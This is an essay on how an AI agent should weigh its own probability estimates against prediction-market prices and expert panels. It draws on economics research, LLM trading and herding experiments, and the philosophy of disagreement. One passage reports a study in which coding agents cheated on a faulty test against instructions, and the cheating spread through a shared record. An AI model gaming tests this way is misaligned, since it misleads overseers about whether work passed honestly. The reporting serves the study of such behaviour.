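In some markets, people trade against a formula called an automated market maker, which always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. Whoever runs the market covers the formula's losses in return for the information in the price. In the version that Galanis used in the experiment described below, a trader who moves the price from 50 cents to the correct answer earns about £69. The formula trades with everyone, so a trader learns nothing from its taking the other side, though the last person to move the price may still have known something.

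The remaining reason is a difference in priors or in how people read the evidence. The other trader may have seen the same evidence as the agent and still put the chance at 40%. Her willingness to sell then doesn't reveal a fact the agent is missing, but the agent has to explain why its way of reading the evidence is better.

Economists usually treat a voluntary trade as a gain for both sides. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) argues that this does not hold when the trade rests only on differing beliefs. When two people swap an apple for a pear because their tastes differ, neither is mistaken, but when they bet because one thinks an event likely and the other thinks it unlikely, at least one must be. The paper therefore counts a trade as an improvement only if everyone consents and there is a single probability at which everyone involved would want it.

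A plain bet at 55 cents fails this requirement, because the buyer gains on average only if the chance is above 55%, and the seller only if it is below. The supplier's hedge passes, because at 56% the buyer expects a $5 profit and the supplier still prefers the lower risk. A bet that fails is not necessarily harmful, since people may enjoy betting and their bets can produce prices that help third parties. But an AI agent can't justify such a bet just by saying that both sides agreed to it. If a brokerage's agents bet against each other on behalf of different customers, those customers as a group gain no money and pay the fees.

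### Can AI agents infer what other traders know?

Bob avoided the 42-cent bet by considering what Alice would have done in a state other than the true one. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can reason similarly from prices. Three AI traders took turns buying and selling a contract on whether a company's profits would exceed a certain level. The answer depended on three yes-or-no signals, each equally likely to be yes or no. No trader saw all three, but together they always had enough information to determine the answer. They knew the rules and could watch the price, so each could in principle work out the missing signals from the others' trades.

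Galanis used four information structures. The table gives the prices that would follow if every trader reasoned correctly and moved the price to her own estimate. It also gives the share of markets that ended within 10 cents of the contract's true value, for the four strongest teams in January 2026 and for teams of newer models in April.

| Structure | Each trader sees | Contract pays if | Correct prices after three trades | Solved, best January teams | Solved, April teams |
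|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One signal | At least two are yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | One signal | All three are yes | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | One signal | All three are yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | The two signals the others share with her | Exactly two are yes | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The medium and hard structures have the same rules, but in the medium one the third trader's signal is no, so she knows the answer without looking at the price. In the hard one her signal is yes, and she has to infer from the first two trades that the other signals are yes as well. With the January models, the typical market gave the right answer a probability of almost 1 in the easy and medium structures, but only 0.73 in the hard one and 0.50 in the very hard one.

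In the very hard structure all three signals are yes, so the contract pays nothing. The first trader sees two yes signals and cannot tell whether the third is yes, so the price should be 0.50. The second trader is in the same position and should leave the price there. The third trader has to notice that the second would have moved the price to 1 if the signal hidden from the third had been no. She can therefore infer from the unchanged price that her hidden signal is yes, much as Bob could infer from Alice's repeated 1/3 that the state was not 4. This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat but their own. The models described the puzzle fairly accurately when asked about it separately, but none seemed to recognize it while trading.

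The April teams used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the very hard structure, they ended within 10 cents of the wrong answer in only 10.4% of markets, compared with 30.3% for all the January teams. But they did not find the right answer more often. Two thirds of their markets ended near 0.50, compared with 37.6% for the January teams. The limit may have moved since then, because stronger models have come out. For an agent with money at stake, ending near 0.50 is much better than being confidently wrong, but an agent that reasons no deeper than this could still accept the 42-cent bet.

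The traders also lost money, although the market was designed so that correct trading would earn them £25 each on average. The January traders lost an average of £46. After adjusting for other factors, Galanis estimated that the first trader lost about £58 and the second about £100, while the third gained about £20. Profits rose with a model's own score on a general capability index and fell as the average score in the market rose. A more capable model therefore helps an agent less if the other traders upgrade too. Letting the traders post public comments did not measurably change accuracy, perhaps partly because they often did not reveal their signals.

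### A different meaning of "trade"

*Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) describes its result as a "computational inversion" of the no-trade theorem. It finds that AI agents with slightly different computing power can always reach a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player could do better by changing only her own strategy. Agents with identical power sometimes cannot, and the paper defines this failure as "trade." Its model has no exchange of assets, no price and no private information, so the result does not show that copies of one model would keep trading contracts with each other.

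Each player commits to an endless sequence of moves that repeats after a fixed number of steps, and more computing power means a longer repeating pattern. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If both patterns have 100 steps, the first player could win every round by copying the other's pattern, and the second could do so by reversing the first's, so at least one of them would always want to switch. If the patterns have 100 and 101 steps, every move in one eventually meets every move in the other equally often. A player whose pattern is half heads and half tails then leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

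The theorem covers all finite two-player games, but it assumes that agents always use their full power. If they may use shorter patterns than they can, Matching Pennies has no equilibrium. The result is relevant to whether similar agents' strategies stabilize, but it gives an agent no reason to discount the possibility that the person selling it a contract knows more than it does.

### What trading losses show

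Most prediction-market users seem to lose money. Pew Research Center (2026) examined 11,989 Polymarket accounts from May 7 to June 19, 2026, and found that 56% lost money, most of them less than $100. On the November midterm elections, more than half of Polymarket accounts lost money, while the top 1% took 91% of the profits, about $23 million (CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*). The share is higher when users report their own results. Nearly eight in ten said they had lost money in the survey covered by Scripps News' *Nearly 8 in 10 prediction market users say they lost money* (2026). Ordinary Kalshi users have lost about half a billion dollars since the platform's launch, and professionals have taken most of the profits, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026).

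These figures should make an agent cautious, but they do not show that the losers traded against people with better information. Suppose 1,000 people each buy one 10-cent contract, every contract has a 10% chance of paying, and the events are unrelated. About 900 people will lose and about 100 will collect all the winnings, even though nobody had better information than anyone else. InGame reports that Polymarket users place 63% of their trades at prices below 10 cents or above 90 cents. The share of accounts that lose therefore depends heavily on which side of these lopsided bets people choose.

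Fees and poor judgment add to the losses. *Makers and Takers*, by Burgi, Deng and Whelan, reports that cheap contracts on Kalshi win far less often than buyers need to break even after fees, while expensive ones yield a small profit. A buyer who regularly overpays for long shots will lose even to someone who knows nothing about the event.

The winners' methods also suggest more than one explanation for their success. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades and found that successful traders tend to post offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones accept available prices. If adverse selection alone explained the results, posting offers would be dangerous, because informed traders could accept the mispriced ones. Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' results, and note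 that even the modest persistence of good performance may not reflect skill. A single suspicious win is even weaker evidence. After The New York Times questioned one trader's winning Senate bets, *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting* (Abrams, 2026) examined the trader's wider record and found that it suggested other explanations.

An agent can look for adverse selection more directly in its own orders. It can bid on many contracts on events it considers 70% likely, then compare how often the events happened when its bids were filled with how often they happened when similar bids were not. If the events happened 70% of the time when its bids went unfilled but only 55% of the time when they were filled, the sellers probably knew something the agent did not. If the events happened 55% of the time in both groups, the agent was simply overconfident.

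## How much information a consensus contains

If an agent believes an event is 70% likely and the market price is 55 cents, how far it should move toward the price depends on how much evidence the price reflects. To judge that, the agent needs to know how traders' beliefs determine the price and how many of the traders investigated the question themselves.

### When a price is an average of beliefs

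*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proved that a market price is exactly the wealth-weighted average of traders' beliefs if they all size their bets by the Kelly rule, which maximizes the long-run growth of wealth. At a market price m, a trader with wealth w and belief p then buys w(p − m) / [m(1 − m)] contracts, or sells if this is negative. Purchases equal sales only when m is the wealth-weighted average of the beliefs.

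Suppose Carol has $600 and gives the event a 45% chance, while Dan has $400 and gives it 70%. Weighted by money, their average estimate is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.55. At 55 cents, Dan wants to buy about 242 contracts and Carol wants to sell about 242. If they swapped bank balances, the price would be 60 cents, even though neither had learned anything.

The proof assumes that traders do not use the price to infer what other people know. It also depends on how much they are willing to risk. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considered traders who care only about average profit and therefore stake their whole budget whenever the price differs from their belief. If a share s of the money goes on "yes" at price m, it buys s/m contracts, and the rest buys (1 − s)/(1 − m) contracts on "no". The two numbers of contracts must match, so s equals m. If budgets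 are unrelated to beliefs, a price of 55 cents then means that 55% of traders put the chance above 55%, but the price does not show how far above. Their average belief could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%, a range that includes the agent's 70%.

Few people stake everything they have on a small disagreement, so Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, modelled traders with several standard levels of risk aversion. When traders' beliefs spanned ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average belief. The gap grew when traders disagreed more widely and when the price was close to $0 or $1.

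Wolfers and Zitzewitz also examined a real contract, on George W. Bush's re-election as US president in 2004. It traded at 55 cents on the eve of the election, when polls showed that about 62% of people expected him to win. They worked out which distributions of belief could produce both figures, assuming that traders' beliefs resembled the public's. In each one, the average belief was close to 55%.

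An agent can therefore treat a mid-range price as a rough average of beliefs, and Manski's range as a worst case. But the agent wants to know how likely the event is, and an average belief helps only if it tends to be accurate. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) made this point in reply to Manski, who had not shown that any other way of combining people's information predicts better. Averages can be hard to beat. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite an online sports forecasting contest in which the plain average of all the forecasts did better than 99.7% of participants.

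### Do accurate traders end up with the money?

Weighting beliefs by wealth makes sense if the people with the most money got it by being right, a process economists call market selection. If the event happens, Dan's $400 grows to about $509 and Carol's $600 shrinks to about $491. If each holds the same belief about the next contract as about this one, its price will be nearly 58 cents. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that money moves between Kelly bettors exactly as Bayes' rule would move probability between competing hypotheses.

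They also proved a limit on how badly such a market can do. They scored each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so lower totals are better. The market's total can never exceed the best trader's by more than ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of the money. If that trader started with 1%, the limit is 4.6, however many contracts the market prices. Answering 50% on a question adds 0.69 to the total, so the limit is equivalent to about seven such answers.

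However, even the best trader may be inaccurate. *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Kets, Pennock and colleagues) simulated two traders who bet repeatedly on an event with a true chance of 60%. One always believed the chance was 30%, and the other 80%. When both bet the full Kelly amount, the trader at 80% eventually took all the money and the price settled at 80 cents. When they bet only a hundredth of that amount, both survived and the average price was close to 60 cents. Losing the trader at 30% made the price less accurate because that trader's error had offset the winner's.

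Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Far from the Madding Crowd*, analyzed the same kind of market mathematically and reached a less optimistic conclusion about small bets. Except in special cases, the price does not settle at the true probability even on average, and it can be less accurate than one of the two traders. These models also leave out the new customers who keep bringing money to real markets, and their results depend on a long series of similar bets. For a one-off political question, an agent has little reason to assume that selection has already made the price accurate.

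### Long shots, distant dates and thin trading

Prices near 0 or $1 need the most correction. Someone who sells a 5-cent contract risks 95 cents to gain 5, so people who think a long shot is overpriced tend to run out of money before they can correct the price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz show that this can leave long shots overpriced, although very cautious traders can push prices the other way. Burgi and colleagues found that long shots on Kalshi are overpriced. An agent that estimates 2% where the price is 5 cents may therefore have found a known bias, and fees could easily make it unprofitable to exploit.

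A distant payout date distorts a contract's price because the money tied up in it could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose everyone gives an event a 95% chance, and the contract pays $1 in two years if it happens. If a safe bond earns 4% a year, the contract is worth 0.95/1.04², or about 88 cents, which is seven cents less than the probability implies. Lost interest can also keep the price of a near-impossible event too high, because betting against it earns less than the bond. Selling a contract at 3 cents on something impossible ties up 97 cents for two years to earn 3, while the bond would earn about 8. A platform that pays interest on open positions removes much of this distortion.

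In a thinly traded market, the reported price may be one at which nobody will trade. If the best bid is 45 cents and the lowest offer is 65, the reported price is usually the midpoint, 55. An agent that thinks the event is 70% likely would have to pay 65 cents to buy.

More trading does not reliably make a market more accurate, though. Asterisk (2026) analyzed Kalshi and Polymarket contracts and found that among those lasting at least 90 days, about a quarter of the total, contracts with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter contracts, there was no statistically significant relationship. One possible reason is that a large volume can come from a few people betting thousands of dollars each. Some of the markets with the least trading did miss badly. Kalshi's early COVID-19 contracts averaged about $8,000 in trading, and one on German case numbers stood at 3% a week before the Omicron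 variant hit, then paid out.

### How deference empties a consensus

Even a large crowd's consensus may contain very little information if its members copied each other. Suppose people decide in turn whether to buy or sell a contract whose price stays fixed at 50 cents. Each person has done private research that points the right way 70% of the time, and can see what earlier people did but not what their research found.

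If the first two people buy, the third can infer that both found favorable evidence, which puts the odds of the event at 49 to 9. If her own research is unfavorable, she multiplies by 3/7 and gets 7 to 3, which is still a 70% chance, so she buys anyway. The fourth person can't learn anything about her research from her purchase, so he is in the same position she was, as is everyone after him. This is an information cascade, and it begins as soon as one side leads by two.

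Cascades can easily start in the wrong direction. Suppose people follow their own research when the evidence is evenly balanced. From that point, the next two people are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Either result starts a cascade, so 9 out of every 58 cascades, or about 15.5%, are wrong. Otherwise the two people cancel out and the process starts again. A cascade begins after three or four people on average. A thousand purchases in a row would give the same 84.5% confidence as the first two, while a majority of eleven people who announced their own findings would be right 92% of the time.

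A price that moves after each trade can prevent a cascade. Hansen and Lee (2025) explain how in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, using a laboratory market with the same 70% signals. After two purchases, the price would rise to about 84 cents. A third trader with unfavorable research values the contract at only 70 cents, so she sells, and her research affects the price. Cascades can return if whoever sets the price doubts that the traders know anything and so adjusts it too slowly. They are a greater danger for ratings, endorsements and download counts, where no price rises as the crowd grows.

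Deference can also remove information from a market's price. Betting a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount is equivalent to moving one's estimate part of the way to the price and then betting the full amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that when traders do this, the price is an average of their independent estimates, each weighted by the trader's wealth multiplied by the share of her own estimate that she keeps. A trader who defers completely has a weight of zero. If 99 of 100 traders do so, the price equals the remaining trader's estimate. If all of them do, the formula divides zero by zero and the price is undefined.

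The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz identified a similar paradox in 1980. If a price already reflected everything that research could reveal, nobody could earn back the cost of doing the research. People would stop doing it, and the price would no longer reflect what research could reveal. Prices therefore have to stay inaccurate enough for people to recover the cost of the research that improves them. An agent should expect smaller errors where research is cheap and many people are betting than where the facts are expensive to obtain.

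Learning from a consensus can also make it less accurate. When Bottazzi and Giachini let traders adjust their beliefs to past prices, the prices moved further from the true probability. They compare this to experiments by Lorenz and colleagues, in which people's estimates became more similar but no more accurate after they saw each other's. This is another reason for an agent to publish its independent estimate even when it acts on a different one.

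### Forecasters who make the same mistakes

People who never see each other's answers can still be wrong together, because they read the same newspaper or learned the same theory. Error correlation measures how far they are wrong on the same questions, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair has an error correlation of r, their average is as reliable as that of this many independent forecasters:

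n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this measure to a 1965 result by the statistician Leslie Kish. The measure follows from the variance of an average. Independent errors average out as more forecasters join, but shared error does not, so the effective number of forecasters can never exceed 1/r.

| Error correlation | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Upper limit |
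|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Ten agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide less information than two independent agents, and adding ninety more barely helps. Errors by language models from different companies seem to be even more correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites earlier research that puts the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

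That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human figures come from different questions and chance alone can make errors correlate. For example, two forecasters who give every coin toss a 50% chance have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a mistake. A better test is whether combining the models improves accuracy. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three AI agents judged how prediction-market questions had turned out, and their errors had correlations between 0.53 and 0.69. Combining their judgments raised accuracy by about one percentage point, whereas it would have risen by about nine if their errors had been independent. The agents often failed together because the evidence they retrieved was ambiguous or misleading.

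*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found an even more extreme result for stock picks. Calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected of independent voters with the same individual accuracy. An agent with a 70% estimate learns very little from finding that two other models agree.

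### Markets made of one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested markets in which every trader was a copy of the same model. Ten agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, each started with $100 and traded on which of two answers to a quiz question was correct. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Markets of 5, 20 and 40 agents did no better.

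Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. In one 70-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised the model's accuracy from 68% to 78%, so an operator wouldn't want to skip it just to get more varied mistakes.

Agents from different model families had an average correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.68 for agents running the same model, so ten agents from different families are equivalent to 2.2 independent agents rather than 1.4. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. The experiment used small models and questions chosen to expose common misconceptions, which may inflate the correlations, and it did not involve forecasting.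 The result still matters for a real market in which many customers' agents run on the same few models, because a hundred such agents buying at 55 cents could be repeating one analysis.

### What a price adds for a strong analyst

Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, distinguishes traders who move a price because they found new facts from those who analyzed public records unusually well. For example, one investor visits a supplier and discovers strong, unreported orders, while another uses a powerful AI model to find a pattern in public reports. Both trades move the price, but only the supplier visit adds a fact that was not already public.

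Shimao measures information as a reduction in uncertainty and splits what a weak analyst learns from a price into two parts. The first is what a strong analyst who had fully worked through the public record would still learn from the price. The second is how much seeing the price reduces the strong analyst's advantage over the weak one.

Better AI can increase one of these parts while reducing the other. A model that can infer a company's sales from public reports has less to learn from the supplier's orders, so it trades less on them and the price reflects them less. As advanced AI spread in Shimao's numerical market, a strong analyst got about 13% less information from prices and a weak one got about 36% more. When Shimao trained neural networks to trade, seeing the price became 12.4% more useful to limited forecasters and 6.8% less useful to advanced ones. The benefit of upgrading to a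 stronger model fell by 44%, because prices already contained much of its analysis.

Evidence from outside these simulated markets is more modest. Across 58,807 quarterly earnings results from US companies, adding current market data such as the share price reduced a simple model's forecasting error by 0.60% and a richer model's by 0.14%. Shimao also gave two language models a hypothetical private estimate of a company's next earnings. When past stock returns were available, GPT-6.1 Sol moved its forecast about 6% less in response to the estimate than the older GPT-5.2 did.

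An agent that has read every public filing should therefore expect to learn less from a price than a casual reader would, provided its analysis is as good as the traders'. But it still cannot learn about the supplier's orders from those filings. The price is most useful to such an agent when it moves and nothing in the public record explains why.

### Do AI agents follow the crowd?

Hansen and Lee repeated a laboratory experiment using four language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, in place of the original 32 finance professionals in London. Participants traded on private signals that were right 70% of the time. In the version where following one's own signal is always best, the models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. Cascades made up about 9% of the models' decisions and around 20% of the professionals'.

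The models were less prone to herding partly because they ignored what other people's trades revealed. In one session, after four sales had pushed the price down to about 16, two agents were willing to buy even if their own signal was bad, because a bad signal alone implied a value of 30. In a version where herding was the best choice in just over a third of decisions, none of the models ever herded. After Hansen and Lee told them when herding would be profitable, their average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. These models are now old, but the results show that an agent can resist a crowd for a bad reason.

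In a different setting, language models herded more than people. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had agents recommend unfamiliar songs after reading the lyrics. Some agents saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. Across 13 models, seeing these counts shifted recommendations away from the agents' independent choices, on average about nine times as far as in a well-known human experiment. When the songs were also listed in order of popularity, the shift was about four times as large as in the human experiment. The human crowds drifted back toward the songs people liked on their own in 15 of 16 trials, but the AI crowds did this much less consistently. The comparison is rough because the people listened to different songs and downloaded them.

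The difference may come from the information each agent had of its own. Hansen and Lee gave every trader a signal with a stated accuracy, which a model could use to calculate a value. The song experiment had no right answer, so popularity was the clearest information available.

Stronger models herded less in the song experiment, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when popularity determined the order. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports the opposite for agents that deliberate in sequence. Its large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected the first agent's decision. The paper suggests that capable models write explanations that sound authoritative, so they are harder to challenge. If so, an agent that shows others its conclusion and reasoning before they start could do more harm than one that shows only a count.

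Agents also copy each other's conduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. When an AI reviewer had marked the cheat "rejected", 34% still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

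These agents may have learned a working method from the record rather than changed their minds about the rule. Either way, an observer who counted ten agents passing the test the same way would be counting one idea ten times. Dissent reduced cheating when it came early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did after an honest agent posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning. In another, where the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

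### Telling a strong consensus from a weak one

An agent can rarely measure how correlated people's errors are or observe an information cascade directly, but it can often find out how a consensus formed. Questions about how it formed also apply when experts agree and there is no market price.

| Question | For a market price | For a panel of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Did people reach a view before seeing the others'? | Did many separate trades set the price, or one large order? | Did members write down their views before the discussion? |
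| How much separate evidence do they have? | Do any traders have sources beyond the public record? | How many independent studies support the advice? |
| Does the consensus respond to news? | Did the price move when relevant facts came out? | Has the panel changed its advice after new studies? |
| Can a dissenter gain by being right? | Can she bet enough, and get paid soon enough, to cover her costs? | Can she disagree without damaging her career? |
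| How often has it been right before? | How often did similar contracts at this price pay out? | How often did later studies overturn its advice? |

Suppose a national panel of twelve specialists recommends drug A over drug B. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they count as fewer than two independent judges. Their errors could be that correlated if they all rely on the same two trials and the chair spoke first. Support from four other national panels adds little if those panels mainly cite this one. But specialists who have treated hundreds of patients with both drugs may know things that no trial has reported, and the agent should give that experience more weight than another reading of the same papers.

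The hospital's agent disagrees with the panel only about patients over eighty. The panel may have excellent evidence that drug A works better in general without having considered that age group separately. In that case, there is hardly any consensus on the agent's question, however many specialists signed the recommendation. The agent can check whether the trials enrolled patients that old and ask a panel member whether the panel discussed them.

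## How much weight an agent's own estimate deserves

When an agent independently estimates a probability of 70% and the market price is 55 cents, its final estimate usually falls between the two. The result depends on the agent's "own weight", the share, from 0 to 1, that it gives its independent estimate when combining it with the consensus. With an own weight of w, the final estimate is 0.70w + 0.55(1 − w). Philosophers who write about disagreement seldom give a number for this weight, but most of their views imply one.

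| View | Own weight | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Full deference to the market | 0 | 55% |
| Equal weight | 0.5 | 62.5% |
| Total evidence | Higher if the agent read its evidence correctly | Usually between 55% and 70% |
| Steadfast | 1 | 70% |

### Equal weight

Two friends work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They are equally sober and have been right equally often in the past. The philosopher David Christensen used this case in 2007 to argue that each should think the other's answer about as likely to be right as her own. Neither can settle the disagreement by pointing to her own arithmetic, because that is what they disagree about. Christensen concluded that people should judge the other side's reliability on grounds independent of the disputed reasoning. An agent breaks this rule if it dismisses the traders on the grounds that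 the regulatory filing plainly supports 70%.

Adam Elga made the rule more precise the same year. Before working on a question, the agent should estimate how likely it is to be the one who is right if it and the other judge disagree. If they do disagree, it should keep that estimate, which is 50% against an equally good judge and lower against a better one.

Elga's main argument is that people who favor their own judgment over an equal's will conclude, without evidence, that they are better. Suppose an agent disagrees with an equally good forecaster on 40 yes-or-no questions and gives itself a 70% chance of being right each time. It will expect to have been right on 28 of them and the other forecaster on 12, so it will conclude that it is the better forecaster, although nobody has learned any of the outcomes.

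To apply the rule to a market, the agent must decide how many judges the price represents. If the price counts as one judge, the agent's final estimate is 62.5%. If it represents 99 traders who worked separately and are each as good as the agent, the agent's own estimate gets a weight of 1/100 and its final estimate is 55.15%. *Ingroup Deference*, an essay on when a community should trust its own views, raises a related problem, which is that splitting the difference cannot settle a dispute because the people on the other side presumably think they have already given everyone else's opinion the right weight.

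Always meeting the other side halfway can also spread doubt widely. Barker (2023), in *Deep Disagreement, Epistemic Norms, and Epistemic Self-trust*, describes two colleagues who disagree about whether a laboratory created Covid-19. Connie favors explanations in which somebody intended what happened, while Tessa has no such preference and goes by what most scientists think. If each had to give up her way of weighing evidence whenever the other's gave a different answer, both would have to suspend judgment on many questions unrelated to viruses. Barker allows for a mixed response, in which a person keeps her general method but withholds the conclusion it gives in one case. An agent that relies on how often similar events happened in the past could likewise move to the market's 55% on this contract and keep its method for the next one.

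### The total evidence view

Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view leaves out how well each person reasoned. He imagines two people whose shared evidence supports a 30% chance. Both misread it, one as 70% and the other as 90%. If they split the difference at 80%, they have followed the equal weight view, yet they are still 50 points above what their evidence supports. On Kelly's total evidence view, the original evidence still counts alongside the fact that someone disagrees, so someone who read it correctly should move less than someone who misread it. Kelly accepts that when many independent judges agree, their opinions can outweigh one's own reading almost completely.

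People who misread the evidence usually feel as sure of their reading as people who got it right. If they can't tell whether their reasoning was sound, it is hard for them to follow advice to move less toward the consensus when it was.

An agent can sometimes find out, though. Its 70% depends on the claim that the filing is 3.5 times as likely to appear when the event is coming than when it isn't. Suppose the agent looks up 100 past cases and finds that such a filing preceded 35 of the 50 events and appeared in 10 of the 50 cases with no event. Those rates are 70% and 20%, a ratio of 3.5. If the agent instead took the ratio from a general impression of how regulators behave, it has much less reason to keep its estimate when the traders disagree.

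### Staying steadfast

A steadfast agent stays at 70%. David Enoch gives this position some of its best support, although he doesn't think people should ignore disagreement. He argues that a person can't treat her own judgment as one instrument among several, because she has to use it to read the others. She even uses it to decide that the other person is equally reliable.

The equal weight view also seems to undermine itself. Capable philosophers reject it, so anyone who follows it ought to give those philosophers' opinion equal weight and lose confidence in the rule. Elga replied in 2010 that a basic rule for handling disagreement has to make an exception for itself. This avoids the contradiction, but someone who thinks we can hold firm when peers disagree may wonder why only that belief gets protection.

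The obvious reply to Enoch is that people can use their judgment to discover that it is unreliable. A pilot who knows that thin air impairs reasoning can distrust a calculation that seems clear to her. The reply is stronger for an AI agent, because its developers can test its reliability without seeing the question from its point of view. They can score hundreds of its estimates against outcomes, and they can run it again on the same documents to see whether its estimate changes, say from 70% to 62%.

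### Deferring to an expert

An agent that defers fully to an expert adopts her probability and gives its own no weight. If the expert knows everything the agent knows and interprets it better, any departure from her estimate makes the agent less accurate on average.

Experts rarely know everything the agent knows. The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished experts who deserve deference because they have more information from experts who deserve it because they evaluate information better. The hospital's agent, which thinks drug B works better for patients over eighty, may have read trials that came out after the specialists wrote their recommendation. It can still defer to their skill by asking what they would recommend given the new trials, and the answer may differ from their original recommendation.

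*Deference Done Better* (2021), by Kevin Dorst and four co-authors, examines a subtler problem with the usual definition of deference, under which the agent learns the expert's probabilities and adopts all of them. Good experts are often modest, meaning that they are unsure whether they deserve deference or even how confident they are. Suppose a specialist gives drug B a 30% chance of being better but is only 90% sure that 30% is her true level of confidence. An agent that has learned her probabilities is certain that her level is 30%. Adopting all of them would also require it to be only 90% certain of this, so it would contradict itself.

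Dorst and his co-authors propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with the expert's probabilities rather than one's own. They prove that this is equivalent to two other conditions:

- For every quantity and every threshold t, learning that the expert's estimate is at least t would leave the agent's own estimate at t or higher.
- The agent expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as its own by every reasonable scoring rule.

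Suppose a forecasting service gives a set of operations at least a 90% chance of success each, but only 75% of them succeed. The agent can't defer to this service in Dorst's sense, because a surgeon who requires an 85% chance of success would operate on its advice when they shouldn't. The service might still be useful to a surgeon who requires only 60%. The agent could also correct the service's numbers, but that would no longer be deference.

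### Modesty and its critics

Gregory Lewis's case for modesty relies on symmetry. In his example, Adam and Beatrice each make an estimate about an oak tree. An outsider would give the two estimates equal weight, and Adam has no reason to favor one just because it is his. When the disagreement is with real experts, Lewis accepts that a person's own estimate should get almost no weight.

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed first asking whether the consensus had any way of becoming accurate. He described three things that can prevent this. The people who make a decision may gain nothing by making it well. People who know the answer may be unable to convince those who decide. Or everyone may be stuck with a bad practice that nobody can abandon alone.

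Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he thought was far too tight. The bank's governors did not earn more by getting the policy right, and no outsider could make money by correcting it. Traders who know that a share is underpriced can push up its price by buying it, but they can't change a central bank's decision by trading. Yudkowsky was also siding with one group of economists against another, which is easier than seeing something that every expert has missed.

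Lewis and Yudkowsky would give the agent nearly the same advice about a heavily traded contract, since anyone who knew better than the price could profit by trading. They differ more about a market where a week of research could earn only a few hundred dollars. The recommendation for patients over eighty is even harder to judge. If both drugs are off patent, no company has much reason to pay for a trial in that age group, and the specialists may gain little by revising their advice.

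One weakness of Yudkowsky's test is that stories about bad incentives are easy to invent after deciding to disagree. The test also shows only that the consensus could be wrong. Specialists with poor incentives might overrate drug B as easily as underrate it, and the agent's own reading of the trials could be worse than theirs.

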